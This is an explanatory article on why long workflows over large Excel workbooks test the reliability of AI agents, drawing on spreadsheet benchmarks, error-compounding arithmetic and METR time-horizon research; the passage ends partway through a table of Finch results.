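# Why long tasks over large spreadsheets test the reliability of AI agents

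## What does a long spreadsheet task ask of an agent?

A spreadsheet program such as Microsoft Excel saves work in a workbook, a file made up of sheets, each of which is a grid of cells. A cell holds either a typed value or a formula that computes a value from other cells. Companies use workbooks to plan budgets, close their quarterly accounts, forecast earnings and value acquisitions, and software firms now sell AI agents to do part of that work. An agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as one that runs code on a file, and reading the results. A long task might require the agent to add new figures to last year's forecast workbook, extend every sheet by a year and return a file that a finance director can send to the bank. This is a workflow, a series of dependent tasks that produces one deliverable, and a single wrong cell can make that deliverable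 useless.

### Why finance works in spreadsheets, and which agents it can buy

In a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2025), 96% of the planning and analysis staff who responded used spreadsheets for planning. CFO Dive, a trade news site, adds that 93% used them for daily or weekly reporting and that all respondents used them at least once a quarter. Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel built for the era of frontier finance* (2026) attributes this reliance to traceability, saying that in Excel "every number traces back to a source". Microsoft has a product to sell, but the point is sound, because a reviewer can click on a reported profit, see its formula and follow it back, cell by cell, to a figure that somebody typed.

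Colleagues also use workbooks to communicate, and an unclear workbook can mislead them even if every sum is correct. *MBABench-2.0*, a test of agents that build financial workbooks, gives the example of Barclays, which in 2008 bought 179 more Lehman Brothers assets than it meant to because of an unclear spreadsheet (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026).

Three products now put an agent inside Excel. Microsoft brought its Copilot assistant's Agent Mode to Windows in January 2026 (Microsoft, *Agent Mode in Excel is now generally available on desktop*, 2026). Since June, Copilot can also list the ranges, formulas and assumptions it intends to change before it acts, and Excel's record of edits marks the changes Copilot made. OpenAI released a test version of ChatGPT for Excel on 5 March 2026 and opened it to all plans on 5 May (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations*,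 2026). ChatGPT for Excel asks permission before it changes a workbook. Anthropic offers Claude for Excel to paying subscribers and suggests requests such as "Change the discount rate to 8% and update dependent calculations."

Anthropic and OpenAI both leave the final check to the user. Anthropic advises against relying on its add-in for final client deliverables without human review, or for audit-critical calculations without verification. In *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*, OpenAI tells users to review formulas, citations and changed cells first. How much checking users need to do depends on how the agents work and how often they make mistakes.

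### The workbook as a program

*Visual Backpropagation* (2019) credits a 2014 monograph by Sestoft with showing that spreadsheets are functional programs, in which the author states how each value follows from other values and the software decides the order of calculation. *Excel as a Turing-complete Functional Programming Environment* (2023) states more bluntly that the spreadsheet as a program "is not a metaphor; it is the reality". That paper was responding to John Raffensperger, who argued in 2001 that people should treat a spreadsheet as a document written for someone to read. An agent has to satisfy both views, since the values must be right and a colleague must be able to see where they came from.

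The example from here on is a firm's small workbook with four sheets, named Assumptions, Forecast, Debt and Summary. On the last three, columns C to E hold the years 2027 to 2029, and amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Cell | What it holds | Content | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions!B1 | growth rate | typed | 5% |
| Assumptions!B2 | interest rate | typed | 6% |
| Forecast!B2 | revenue, 2026 | typed | 1,000 |
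| Forecast!C2 | revenue, 2027 | `=B2*(1+Assumptions!$B$1)` | 1,050 |
| Forecast!C3 | operating profit, 2027 | `=C2*0.2` | 210 |
| Debt!C2 | loan outstanding, 2027 | typed | 500 |
| Debt!C3 | interest, 2027 | `=C2*Assumptions!$B$2` | 30 |
| Summary!C2 | profit before tax, 2027 | `=Forecast!C3-Debt!C3` | 180 |

The name before the exclamation mark is the sheet. When someone copies the revenue formula one column to the right, `B2` becomes `C2`, but the dollar signs keep the reference to the growth rate fixed. Columns D and E repeat the same formulas, and the loan stays at 500 throughout.

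A dependency is a link through which a formula takes a value from another cell. The profit on the Summary sheet depends on two intermediate calculations, operating profit and interest, which in turn depend on the typed inputs. The firm expects to keep 20% of its revenue as operating profit, but this assumption is easy to miss because the 20% is written inside the formula in Forecast!C3 and isn't displayed as a value on any sheet. Real workbooks contain a great deal of this hidden logic.

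Suppose the interest rate rises to 7%. Microsoft's *Excel Recalculation* explains that Excel keeps a tree of which cells depend on which, and marks every direct and indirect dependent of a changed cell as "dirty". Here, Excel recomputes the three interest figures on the Debt sheet and then the three profits on the Summary sheet, and profit for 2027 falls from 180 to 175. The Forecast sheet doesn't change because nothing on it uses the interest rate. By default, Excel recalculates after each change. Owners of very large workbooks sometimes switch to manual calculation to save time, and the displayed figures then stay out of date until somebody triggers a recalculation.

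### One request, step by step

The finance director now writes: "The bank has raised our rate to 7%. Please update the workbook, add 2030 to every sheet and tell me the profit before tax for that year."

What the agent can do about it depends on its harness, the software around the language model that supplies tools, instructions, memory and limits. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes harnesses as encoding assumptions about "what Claude can't do on its own", assumptions that go stale as models improve. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) with 321 business spreadsheet tasks, uses a plain one. The agent gets a command line, a read-only viewer for workbooks and a command to submit the result. It may make one tool call per turn, a turn being one round of model output and tool result, and it has at most 50 turns and no internet. In that harness the director's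 request might go like this:

1. The agent lists the sheets and gets four names back.
2. It opens them in the viewer, which shows formulas as well as values. It needs both, since the value 30 on the Debt sheet gives no clue that it comes from the interest rate.
3. It traces the profit on the Summary sheet back to its inputs, and settles on changing one typed rate and extending three sheets by a column.
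4. It writes and runs a short Python script that makes the changes with openpyxl, a code library for Excel files.
5. It has LibreOffice, a free office suite, recalculate the workbook.
6. It reads the changed cells again. Interest should now be 35 in every year, and profit before tax in 2030 should be 208.1.
7. It submits the file.

Recalculation needs its own step because an Excel file stores the last computed value beside each formula, and a script may not update it. openpyxl's *Simple usage* warns that the library "never evaluates formula". It writes the formula's text and leaves the result blank. Excel fills in the result when a person opens the file, according to an entry in openpyxl's issue thread *formula calculation*. An agent working by script doesn't open the file this way, so if it skips the fifth step, it has no fresh results to check in the sixth.

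Real requests can involve many sheets, many edits and several kinds of work. The tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* average 11.8 sheets and 593.5 cells to change. *Finch* (2025) is a benchmark of 172 finance and accounting workflows, many of them reconstructed from the emails and spreadsheets of the energy company Enron. In 135 of the workflows, the agent has to combine several kinds of work on the same files, such as importing data, finding figures on other sheets, calculating and reporting. On a sample of 20 workflows, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 made between 6 and 107 tool calls, with a median of 16. The number of tasks in a workflow was a poor predictor of the number of calls, and the depth of the business logic and of the links between sheets mattered more.

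The quality of a language model's work can also depend on its harness, the software used to run it. Poeltl and colleagues ran models through coding tools, Excel add-ins, the vendors' own web apps and a simple harness built on openpyxl. With the model held fixed, the share of workbooks that passed changed drastically from one harness to another, so a test score measures the model and harness together. The accuracy of the final figures, however, stayed largely stable across the commercial harnesses.

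### Why the agent rarely sees the whole file

The example has about two dozen filled cells, few enough for an agent to read all at once. The median *Finch* workflow covers 15,000 cells, the average is 157,000 and the largest reaches 3.7 million. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and can hold only so many at a time. When *Finch* fed workbooks to models directly, it wrote out each cell's address, value, data type and formula. At ten tokens per cell, a low estimate for that format, the average workflow comes to about 1.6 million tokens, while the models in that test could hold between 256,000 and 1.05 million.

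At 150,000 tokens, the median workflow would fit in the context window, but it would leave less room for the work. So agents mostly query the file as a programmer would query a database. They print the first rows of a sheet, search for a label, pull out one column, and write code for the rest. Each look shows only part of the file, and the agent has to choose where to look before it knows where the important cells are. Long sessions also lose information, because the record of earlier looks fills the context window. Claude for Excel, for example, automatically condenses long conversations so that it can continue.

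### Three ways to count success

The agent might deliver the director's workbook with one mistake. It changes the rate and adds the 2030 columns, but for 2030 interest it types 30, a number it read from the Debt sheet before the rate changed. The cell should contain a formula that gives 35. A number typed where a formula should be is called a hardcoded value. Because of it, profit before tax for 2030 shows as 213.1 instead of 208.1.

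The cell-level score is the most forgiving measure. *SpreadsheetBench 2* compares the original file with a reference solution and treats every cell that differs as a target. Here there are fifteen:

- the interest rate on the Assumptions sheet;
- three new cells on the Forecast sheet, counting the year heading;
- a heading, a loan balance and four interest figures on the Debt sheet;
- a heading and four profits on the Summary sheet.

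The agent got thirteen of them right, which is 87%.

Task accuracy measures whether the whole output is right. In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, every cell has to match the reference, including those the agent should have left unchanged, so this workbook scores zero. The gap between the two measures is just as wide in practice. On the benchmark's financial modeling tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 got 89.69% of the target cells right on average but completed 34% of the tasks.

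The strict pass rate uses a grading list instead of a reference file. In *GDP.xlsx*, Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) had professionals write 70 workplace requests with a total of 791 yes-or-no criteria, about eleven per request. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for its request. Gemini 4 Argon, the best of the 20 model configurations they tested, passed on 38.3% of attempts. A list for the director's request might require that the rate is 7%, that 2030 appears on all three sheets, that every forecast figure is a live formula, that the 2030 profit is correct, and that nothing else has changed. The imaginary workbook meets only three of these five criteria, so it fails.

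If the agent had typed 35 instead of 30, every displayed value would match, and a comparison of values would give the workbook full marks for cells and for the task. But interest for 2030 would stay at 35 the next time the bank changed its rate. Only the grading list, which requires live formulas, would catch this, so the two whole-task measures would disagree. *SpreadsheetBench 2* acknowledges that comparison with a reference can also reject a sound solution that differs from the expected one. The human graders of *Finch* avoided this by accepting any output that fulfilled the instruction without critical errors, omissions or unintended changes.

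Grading lists have a weakness too, because a model judge, a language model that grades work against written criteria, usually applies them. Poeltl and colleagues checked their judge against human experts and found that it wrongly faulted 1.82% of the criteria that a workbook satisfied. The judge decides 109 criteria, so if its errors are independent, a flawless workbook has a 0.9818<sup>109</sup>, or about 13.5%, chance of passing all of them. They therefore let a workbook fail between one and three criteria at each of four levels of importance, provided that its final figures are all correct. With this allowance, a flawless workbook passes 94.6% of the time. Some faulty workbooks also pass, since the judge missed 11.1% of the real violations.

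A percentage score that gives partial credit can make an agent look much more reliable than it is. An agent that returned the starting workbook unchanged would generally get around 50% on the weighted score that Poeltl and colleagues report alongside their pass rate. OpenAI reports 87.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking on its internal investment banking benchmark, up from 43.7% for GPT-5, but does not explain in its announcement how the score is counted. The director's workbook also scored 87%, counted by cells, even though the profit on its last sheet was wrong.

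## How does one small mistake spoil a whole workbook?

A single typed number spoiled the director's workbook. Failures like this are common in long tasks for two reasons. Each step gives the agent another chance to err, so a long task is more likely than a short one to contain a mistake. A wrong cell also changes every cell that depends on it, so a mistake in an obscure part of the workbook can reach the figures that people act on.

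### Many steps at a small risk each

Suppose that an agent has the same chance e of making a mistake at every step, and that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at the next neither more nor less likely. It gets one step right with probability 1 − e, two steps with probability (1 − e)<sup>2</sup>, and all n steps with probability

success = (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>

An agent that is 99% accurate at each step completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy, it does so 90% of the time.

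Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii applied the same reasoning to people long before anyone gave spreadsheets to agents. According to a table in *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a workbook with 100 formulas, each written with 99% accuracy, has a 63.4% chance of containing an error, and so a 36.6% chance of containing none. (The text beside the table gives the formula as C<sup>N</sup>, apparently by mistake, since the table follows 1 − (1 − C)<sup>N</sup>, where C is the error rate per formula and N is the number of formulas.) At a 5% error rate per formula, a workbook with only ten formulas already has a 40% chance of containing an error, though many people who hear of that rate guess 15% or 20% for a whole workbook.

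Researchers have measured e for people many times. Panko's *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) puts it at 1% to 5% for simple but non-trivial mental work such as writing a line of code. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people built spreadsheets alone and got 3.9% of cells wrong on average. At that rate nearly every large workbook should contain an error, and inspectors who spent several days on each of 85 workbooks did find errors in 94% of them. Commercial auditors did most of those inspections, and companies may send auditors the workbooks they already distrust, so the share among all workbooks could be lower. The share found also depends on how thoroughly people look. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) puts it at only 24% in field audits of 367 workbooks, but adds that most of the older audits used methods unlikely to catch the majority of errors.

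It isn't obvious what to count as a step. When someone copies a revenue formula across ten years, ten cells hold it, but its author worked it out once. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) therefore sets n to the number of unique formulas, and lists workbooks with 3,000 to 150,000 formula cells but only 35 to 350 unique formulas. An agent's tool calls are a poor count too, because one script can contain dozens of separate decisions about which row to read or which sign to use. For numbers of decisions in that range, the chance of a flawless result is:

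| Error rate per decision | 10 decisions | 35 | 100 | 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | 67% | 25% | 2% | about 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 70% | 37% | 3% |
| 0.4% | 96% | 87% | 67% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 70% |

An agent can lower its error rate by checking its work. If the rate is e before checking and the agent correctly repairs a share c of its mistakes, the rate afterwards is e(1 − c). Repairing 90% of mistakes would cut a 1% error rate to 0.1%. Panko summarises nine experiments in which more than 1,000 participants in total inspected spreadsheets and found only 60% of the errors on average. Repairing that share would cut a 1% error rate to 0.4%.

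Some errors are much harder to find than the average one. In one study of experienced developers, three of the 14 errors were each found by fewer than 10% of participants, and half were each found by fewer than 40%. Nobody found all 14. A second check of the same kind will probably catch a smaller share than the first, because the remaining errors are the ones that people find hard to see.

### One wrong input, 49 wrong results

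The 5% growth rate in the example workbook might be wrong. Suppose an agent took it from a market report with one row for each industry, but read the wrong row. The row for the firm's industry gave 3%. Suppose also that the director has since extended the workbook to 2036. In the extended version, the firm spends a fifth of each year's profit before tax on repaying the loan, and its value in 2036 is eight times its operating profit, minus whatever it still owes.

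| Figure for 2036 | With 3% growth | With 5% growth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,343.9 | 1,628.9 | 21% too high |
| Operating profit | 268.8 | 325.8 | 21% too high |
| Loan outstanding | 118.5 | 72.6 | 39% too low |
| Value of the firm | 2,031.8 | 2,533.7 | 25% too high |

The error is easy to miss in the 2027 column, where revenue is 1,050 instead of 1,030, less than 2% too high. But each year's revenue builds on the year before, so after ten years it is about 21% too high (1.05<sup>10</sup>/1.03<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.21). The inflated profits also make the loan appear to be paid off faster, so the debt comes out too low, and the valuation combines both errors.

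One typed number has made 49 formulas return wrong values, even though the formulas themselves are correct. Excel displays an error code such as #DIV/0! when it can't compute a formula, but it can compute all of these. Someone who traces the valuation back cell by cell will find correct formulas and, at the end, a plausible 5%. They would have to open the market report to find the mistake.

How far a mistake spreads depends on where it is in the workbook. The growth rate feeds almost everything in this one. A wrong interest rate would not change revenue or operating profit, and a wrong valuation multiple would affect only one cell. The chance of making a mistake doesn't measure how far it would spread. An agent could easily take great care over its least consequential decision and misread the one number that the other sheets depend on.

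Propagation also makes errors harder to count. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) restates the rule that an auditor should count an error once, in the cell where it occurred, even if it makes dependent cells incorrect. By that rule the ten-year workbook contains one error, while a cell-level score would count 50 wrong cells. The difference matters when people compare an audited error rate with an agent's benchmark score. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) describes an audit of 270,722 formulas in which 1.79% of cells were in error, but each error covered 10.05 cells on average. That comes to about 480 separate errors, or fewer than two per thousand formulas.

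### The half-life of an agent

The decisions in a piece of office work are hard to count, but we can time a person doing it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

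In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. They estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The original estimate, from early 2025, was seven months, and in January 2026 METR (2026) estimated 131 days (about 4.3 months) for the period since 2023.

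A 27-hour horizon still means failing half the tasks of that length, which would be useless to a finance director. The obvious next step is to work out how long a task can be if the agent must almost always succeed. In 2025 Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple way to do this. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of the task is the same however far it has got. The minutes are those a person would need. Success then falls off like the radioactivity of an isotope, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life:

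success = 2<sup>−t/h</sup>

This is the compounding formula again, with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a half-life of 27 hours, or 1,620 minutes, has a 0.04% chance of failing in each minute. It completes half of all 27-hour tasks and a quarter of 54-hour tasks. The task length it can manage at a success rate p is the half-life multiplied by ln(p)/ln(0.5). That gives 8.7 hours for 80% success, 4.1 hours for 90%, and about 23 minutes for 99%. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the length by about ten.

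Ord had some evidence for a constant hazard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR had measured 15. Across the six agents Ord examined, the half-life curve fitted about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord thought that a task might consist of many subtasks in a row, that failing any one of them could make the whole task fail, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to hold up better on long tasks. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would predict about 6% success at twelve hours, but their success rate was still above 20%.

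### Does the risk stay constant?

In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the hazard change. In terms of the 50% horizon, it can be written as

success = 2<sup>−(t/h)<sup>k</sup></sup>

When k is 1, this is Ord's half-life model. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. When it falls, an agent that has got through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For people it was about 0.37.

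This convinced Ord, who withdrew the constant hazard rate two weeks later in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. If the 50% horizon stays the same, a lower k raises the success rate on tasks longer than the horizon but reduces it on shorter tasks, because more failures happen early. If k were 0.6 for the agent with a 27-hour horizon, the length of task it could complete with 99% success would fall from 23 minutes to about a minute and a half.

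However, METR's logistic curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, and the two differ most at high reliability. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long on Hamilton's curve as on METR's, and concludes that such horizons are "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 easy tasks, and METR's suite had 228 tasks.

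These curves can also show a falling hazard when no task gets safer as the work goes on, as Ord had pointed out in a footnote in 2025. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. An agent survives each hour of an easy task with probability 90% and each hour of a hard one with probability 50%, however long it has been working. It succeeds at 70% of one-hour tasks and 53% of two-hour tasks. The second hour therefore looks safer than the first, with a survival rate of 53/70, or 76%, compared with 70%. This happens because the agent fails more of the hard tasks in the first hour, so the tasks that reach the second hour are mostly easy ones.

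Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any curve of Hamilton's kind with k below 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or even a rising one. Zhao then tries to resolve this ambiguity using METR's repeated runs. If the hazard is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task, because either way the agent has to get through two hours. The single long attempt should succeed more often than the pair if the hazard falls, and less often if it rises.

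Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard. The newer data are less clear. Nine of the ten leading models showed the rising pattern in the main analysis, but none showed it in either group when Zhao separated the tasks METR had timed people doing from those whose times it had estimated.

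Even the older result has two possible explanations. An agent's mistakes might make the rest of a task harder, or long tasks might be harder for agents than the time they take humans suggests. The comparison works only if a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour, and METR never tested the same task at two lengths. There is some reason to doubt this assumption. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30, then climbs steadily. Difficulty therefore increases much more from 30 minutes to five hours than from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases in length.

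So it is unclear whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work. The 23-minute figure is best treated as an illustration, and it is probably too long, since Ord now expects 99% horizons to be shorter than a constant hazard implies. The horizon used to calculate it is also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR's earlier suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a modelling mistake, and correcting it cut recent horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time changed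 by less than 10%.

### Where the simple formula goes wrong

The formula for a workbook has the same weakness as the half-life, because it treats every step of every task as equally risky and every mistake as independent, when real errors cluster. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the agent either always succeeded at the task or always failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

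Errors also cluster in spreadsheets. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 34% of the financial modeling tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2*. If its wrong cells had been independent of one another, it would have gotten a task with just 50 target cells entirely right only 0.4% of the time. Some of this clustering happens because a wrong input also makes the cells that depend on it wrong, and some must come from differences between workbooks.

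Such differences make the formula too pessimistic. If half of all workbooks are so clear that the agent never errs, and the other half give it a 2% error rate per step, the average error rate is 1%. The formula then predicts 37% success over 100 steps, but the true figure is 57%. The agent still has only a 13% chance of success on a confusing workbook, and running it again will probably produce another failure.

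Uneven difficulty inside a single workbook has the opposite effect. If 99 steps each have an error rate of 0.5% and one step, perhaps choosing the right row of the market report, has a rate of 50%, the average is again about 1%, but the chance of a flawless result drops to 30%. Eliminating errors in that one step would double the chance to 61%, while eliminating them in the other 99 would raise it only to 50%.

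Some mistakes do no immediate harm. If a hardcoded value happens to be right, every displayed figure is still correct, and *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* classes such a cell as poor practice instead of a wrong result. Other mistakes cancel each other out. If the agent had also entered the profit margin as 16.5% instead of 20%, operating profit for 2036 would have been almost exactly right, but every earlier year would have been wrong. A reviewer who checked only the final year would have approved the workbook. The bottom line is therefore less likely to be wrong than the workbook is to contain a mistake, and how much less likely depends on which figures people use.

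Agents can also correct their mistakes. If an agent types 30, then rereads the cell and replaces the number with a formula, the mistake doesn't make the task fail. The calculation therefore uses the rate of mistakes that survive, e(1 − c). Ord took the constant hazard as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly, but that inference is weaker now that the constant hazard is in dispute. To test recovery directly, researchers could have agents attempt the same task at several lengths, many times each. Zhao points out that they could then plant errors partway through, to distinguish failures to repair a mistake from failures on tasks that were too hard to begin with.

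## Does success fall as a workflow gets longer?

*Finch* (December 2025, revised for a conference in July 2026), also called FinWorkBench, offers a rough comparison of success on shorter and longer workflows. A cleaner test would give agents the same spreadsheet job at several lengths. *Finch* groups 172 finance and accounting workflows, with 384 tasks in total, by the number of tasks in each. GPT 5.1 Pro, the better of the two systems that people graded, passed about half of the workflows with one task but only one of the 18 with four or more. *Finch* attributes the drop to errors that accumulate from step to step, but the numbers fit that explanation poorly.

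### Rebuilding real jobs from old files

Companies rarely let outsiders see their working files, so many of the workflows come from Enron, whose archive holds about 15,000 spreadsheet files and 500,000 emails from 150 employees. GPT-5 searched the emails for messages that stated a business goal, such as revising the 2002 allocations, and mentioned an attached spreadsheet. In rare cases, the thread contained the workbook from both before and after the job, so human annotators only had to write a clean instruction and confirm that the second file contained only the requested change. In other threads, some of the files were missing, and the annotators had to find them among other attachments or make them.

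More workflows came from archives that held successive versions of one workbook. GPT-5 compared the versions and described the work that seemed to have turned one into the next. Experts decided whether the changes formed a coherent task, wrote the instruction, and edited the files so that they differed only in what the instruction asked for. For the rest, experts started from a finished workbook or report, such as one published by the World Bank or the Canadian government, and wrote a request that it would answer. Thirteen cases came from existing benchmarks, ten of them from WideSearch, which tests gathering information on the web. The five annotators spent more than 700 hours on all this work.

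The resulting files are untidy. A workflow covers eight sheets on average and up to 91, and 87% of workflows involve more than one file, counting the finished reference files. The number of formulas per workflow varies widely, with an average of 21,500 and a median of 212.

### Why the pass rates don't compound

Human graders passed 66 of GPT 5.1 Pro's 172 workflows (38.4%) and 43 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's (25.0%). Both agents ran in their vendors' own apps with web browsing on. GPT 5.1 Pro took an average of 16.8 minutes per workflow, and its longest run lasted about an hour and failed. The table shows GPT 5.1 Pro's results by number of tasks, next to the rates expected from compounding.

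| Tasks in the workflow | Workflows | Passed | Predicted by compounding | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 48.6% | (starting point) | 13.1 min |
| 2 | 84 | 42.4% | 23.7% | 17.4 min |
| 3 | 33 | 33.3% | 11.5% | 18.7 min |
| 4 or more | 18 | 5.6% | 5.6% or less | 17.4 min |

The prediction gives every task an independent 48.6% chance of success, so both tasks in a two-task workflow succeed 0.486 × 0.486 of the time. By this rule, GPT 5.1 Pro should have passed about 20 of the two-task workflows and four of the three-task ones. It passed about 36 and 11, which is nearly twice and nearly three times as many. Since the rule is that far off for shorter workflows, its match in the last row is probably a coincidence. That row has only 18 workflows, so one more pass would have doubled the rate.

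Tasks in the same workflow evidently succeed or fail together. If the tasks in two-task workflows were about as hard as standalone tasks, an agent that got one right also got the other right 87% of the time (42.4/48.6). We would expect this when tasks share the same sheets, because the agent can reuse what it learned about the sheets in the first task. If it misidentifies the adjusted revenue column, for example, it will get both the calculation and the chart wrong.

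The pass rate fell from 48.6% (18 of 37) for workflows with one task to 33.3% (11 of 33) for those with three, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five, so the decline may not be real. A mild decline is plausible, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did worse on longer workflows, passing 30.3% of those with one or two tasks and 11.8% of those with more.

Luck is a much less likely explanation for the drop at four tasks. GPT 5.1 Pro passed 42% of the shorter workflows. At that rate, the chance of it passing at most one of 18 would be less than 1 in 1,000. The workflows with four or more tasks were therefore harder for it, but they also differed from the shorter ones in ways other than length.

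### The longest workflows needed the web

According to *Finch*, most of the workflows with four or more tasks involve searching the web. Only 11 workflows in the whole benchmark involve web search. GPT 5.1 Pro passed one of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed none. Ten of the 11 come from WideSearch, and the annotators deliberately extended these with calculations and charts, which is why length and web search overlap in the benchmark.

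In one workflow that *Finch* illustrates, the agent has to find two decades of daily prices for two Chinese share indices, clean them, compute a signal for switching between the two, calculate what the strategy would have earned, and chart the result. Every later figure depends on the downloaded prices. If the agent gets those wrong, it fails the long workflow, but it would also have failed a workflow that consisted only of finding them.

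Excluding the web searches leaves seven or eight long workflows, if "most" of the 18 means at least ten, and GPT 5.1 Pro passed at most one of them. That is a poor result, but from a tiny sample. If the mild decline over the first three rows of the table had continued, the pass rate at four tasks would have been about 28%. An agent with that pass rate would do this badly on seven or eight workflows between 8% and 31% of the time, depending on how the 18 divide. The data are therefore consistent with either a steady decline or a sudden drop.

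A longer workflow is also more likely to include a kind of work that agents do badly. GPT 5.1 Pro passed 39.2% of the workflows that involved calculation, 29.1% of those with structuring or formatting, 25.0% of those with data entry, and none of the three with translation. An agent can easily drop a header or shift a column when translating. These figures are hard to interpret because a failed workflow counts as a failure for every kind of work in it. The agent may have entered the data correctly and made a mistake only in the chart. Still, doing one kind of work badly would be enough to make agents fail long workflows more often, even if their performance didn't decline as they worked.

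PDFs, images and Word documents probably explain little of the difference. *Finch* treats them as a further difficulty because GPT 5.1 Pro passed 35.0% of the 20 workflows that included such files, compared with 38.4% of all workflows. But that gap is less than one workflow, since GPT 5.1 Pro passed seven and 38.4% of 20 is 7.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 25.0% of the workflows with such files, the same as its overall rate.

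### What makes a workflow long?

A more basic problem is that the number of tasks doesn't measure how much work a workflow involves. *Finch* sorts work into nine types, such as calculation, validation and financial modeling, and gives the number of workflows that involve each. Those nine numbers add up to 384, the total number of tasks, so a "task" is a type of work that the workflow includes, however many times the agent has to do it. In one workflow, the agent must check a headcount summary against the staff lists of 39 departments, on sheets with slightly different layouts. It has to correct miscounts, remove departments that no longer exist and add missing ones. All that checking counts as one task, the same as checking a single total.

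The number of tool calls is a second measure of a workflow's length. Claude Opus 4.6 worked through the sample of 20 workflows in March 2026, and the benchmark's makers then compared its output with the reference files. In two cases the agent had left out necessary steps, so they added those steps to its log of calls. The counts therefore estimate how many calls a correct run would need.

| Tasks | Workflows sampled | Tool calls | Average |
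|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 to 16 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 to 18 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 to 25 | 15.0 |
| 4, without web search | 2 | 14 and 17 | 15.5 |
| 4 or 5, with web search | 2 | 107 and 71 | 89.0 |

The introduction to the earlier version gives a median of 16 calls, but the median of the 20 listed counts is 14. Leaving out the two web searches, the average rises by only about one and a half calls per extra task, and the number of calls varies much more than that among workflows with the same number of tasks. Two of the workflows consist of a single calculation, but one took seven calls and the other 13, because in the second the agent had to work out which figures should be negative and which of two accounting methods determined the tax. *Finch* puts business logic ahead of the number of tasks because of such differences, though the evidence is a handful of examples that its makers picked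 as representative.

In one logged run, an agent had to value a power contract under four assumptions about the size of the plant. It spent its first 14 calls listing files and reading instructions, values and formulas, and a single later call ran the script that changed the workbook. The agent filled in the summary figures but never built the monthly cash flows that the valuation needed. The corrected log has 25 calls, most of which went into understanding the workbook. A workflow can therefore be long because its files are hard to understand, even when the request is short.

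File size can matter even when the number of tasks stays the same. *FinSheet-Bench* (2026) asks models separate questions about financial spreadsheets. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each answered about 80% of questions correctly across its 24 files, but only 55% on a large, complex file covering 152 companies and eight funds. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82% both overall and on that file. With only one such file, we can't tell whether size or complexity lowered the other two models' scores. *Finch* doesn't break its results down by file size, so the same problem may partly explain its pass rates.

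Nor is every extra step just another chance to fail. *Finch* also tested five models in a set-up where each had to write one complete script, without seeing what the script did. If the script crashed, the model failed. A model judge, which turned out a little more generous than the human graders, marked the results:

| Model | One script | Vendor's app |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 32.0% | 41.9% (Pro) |
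| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.3% | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 23.8% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.3% | 29.1% |
| Qwen 3 Max | 14.5% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not tested | 43.0% |

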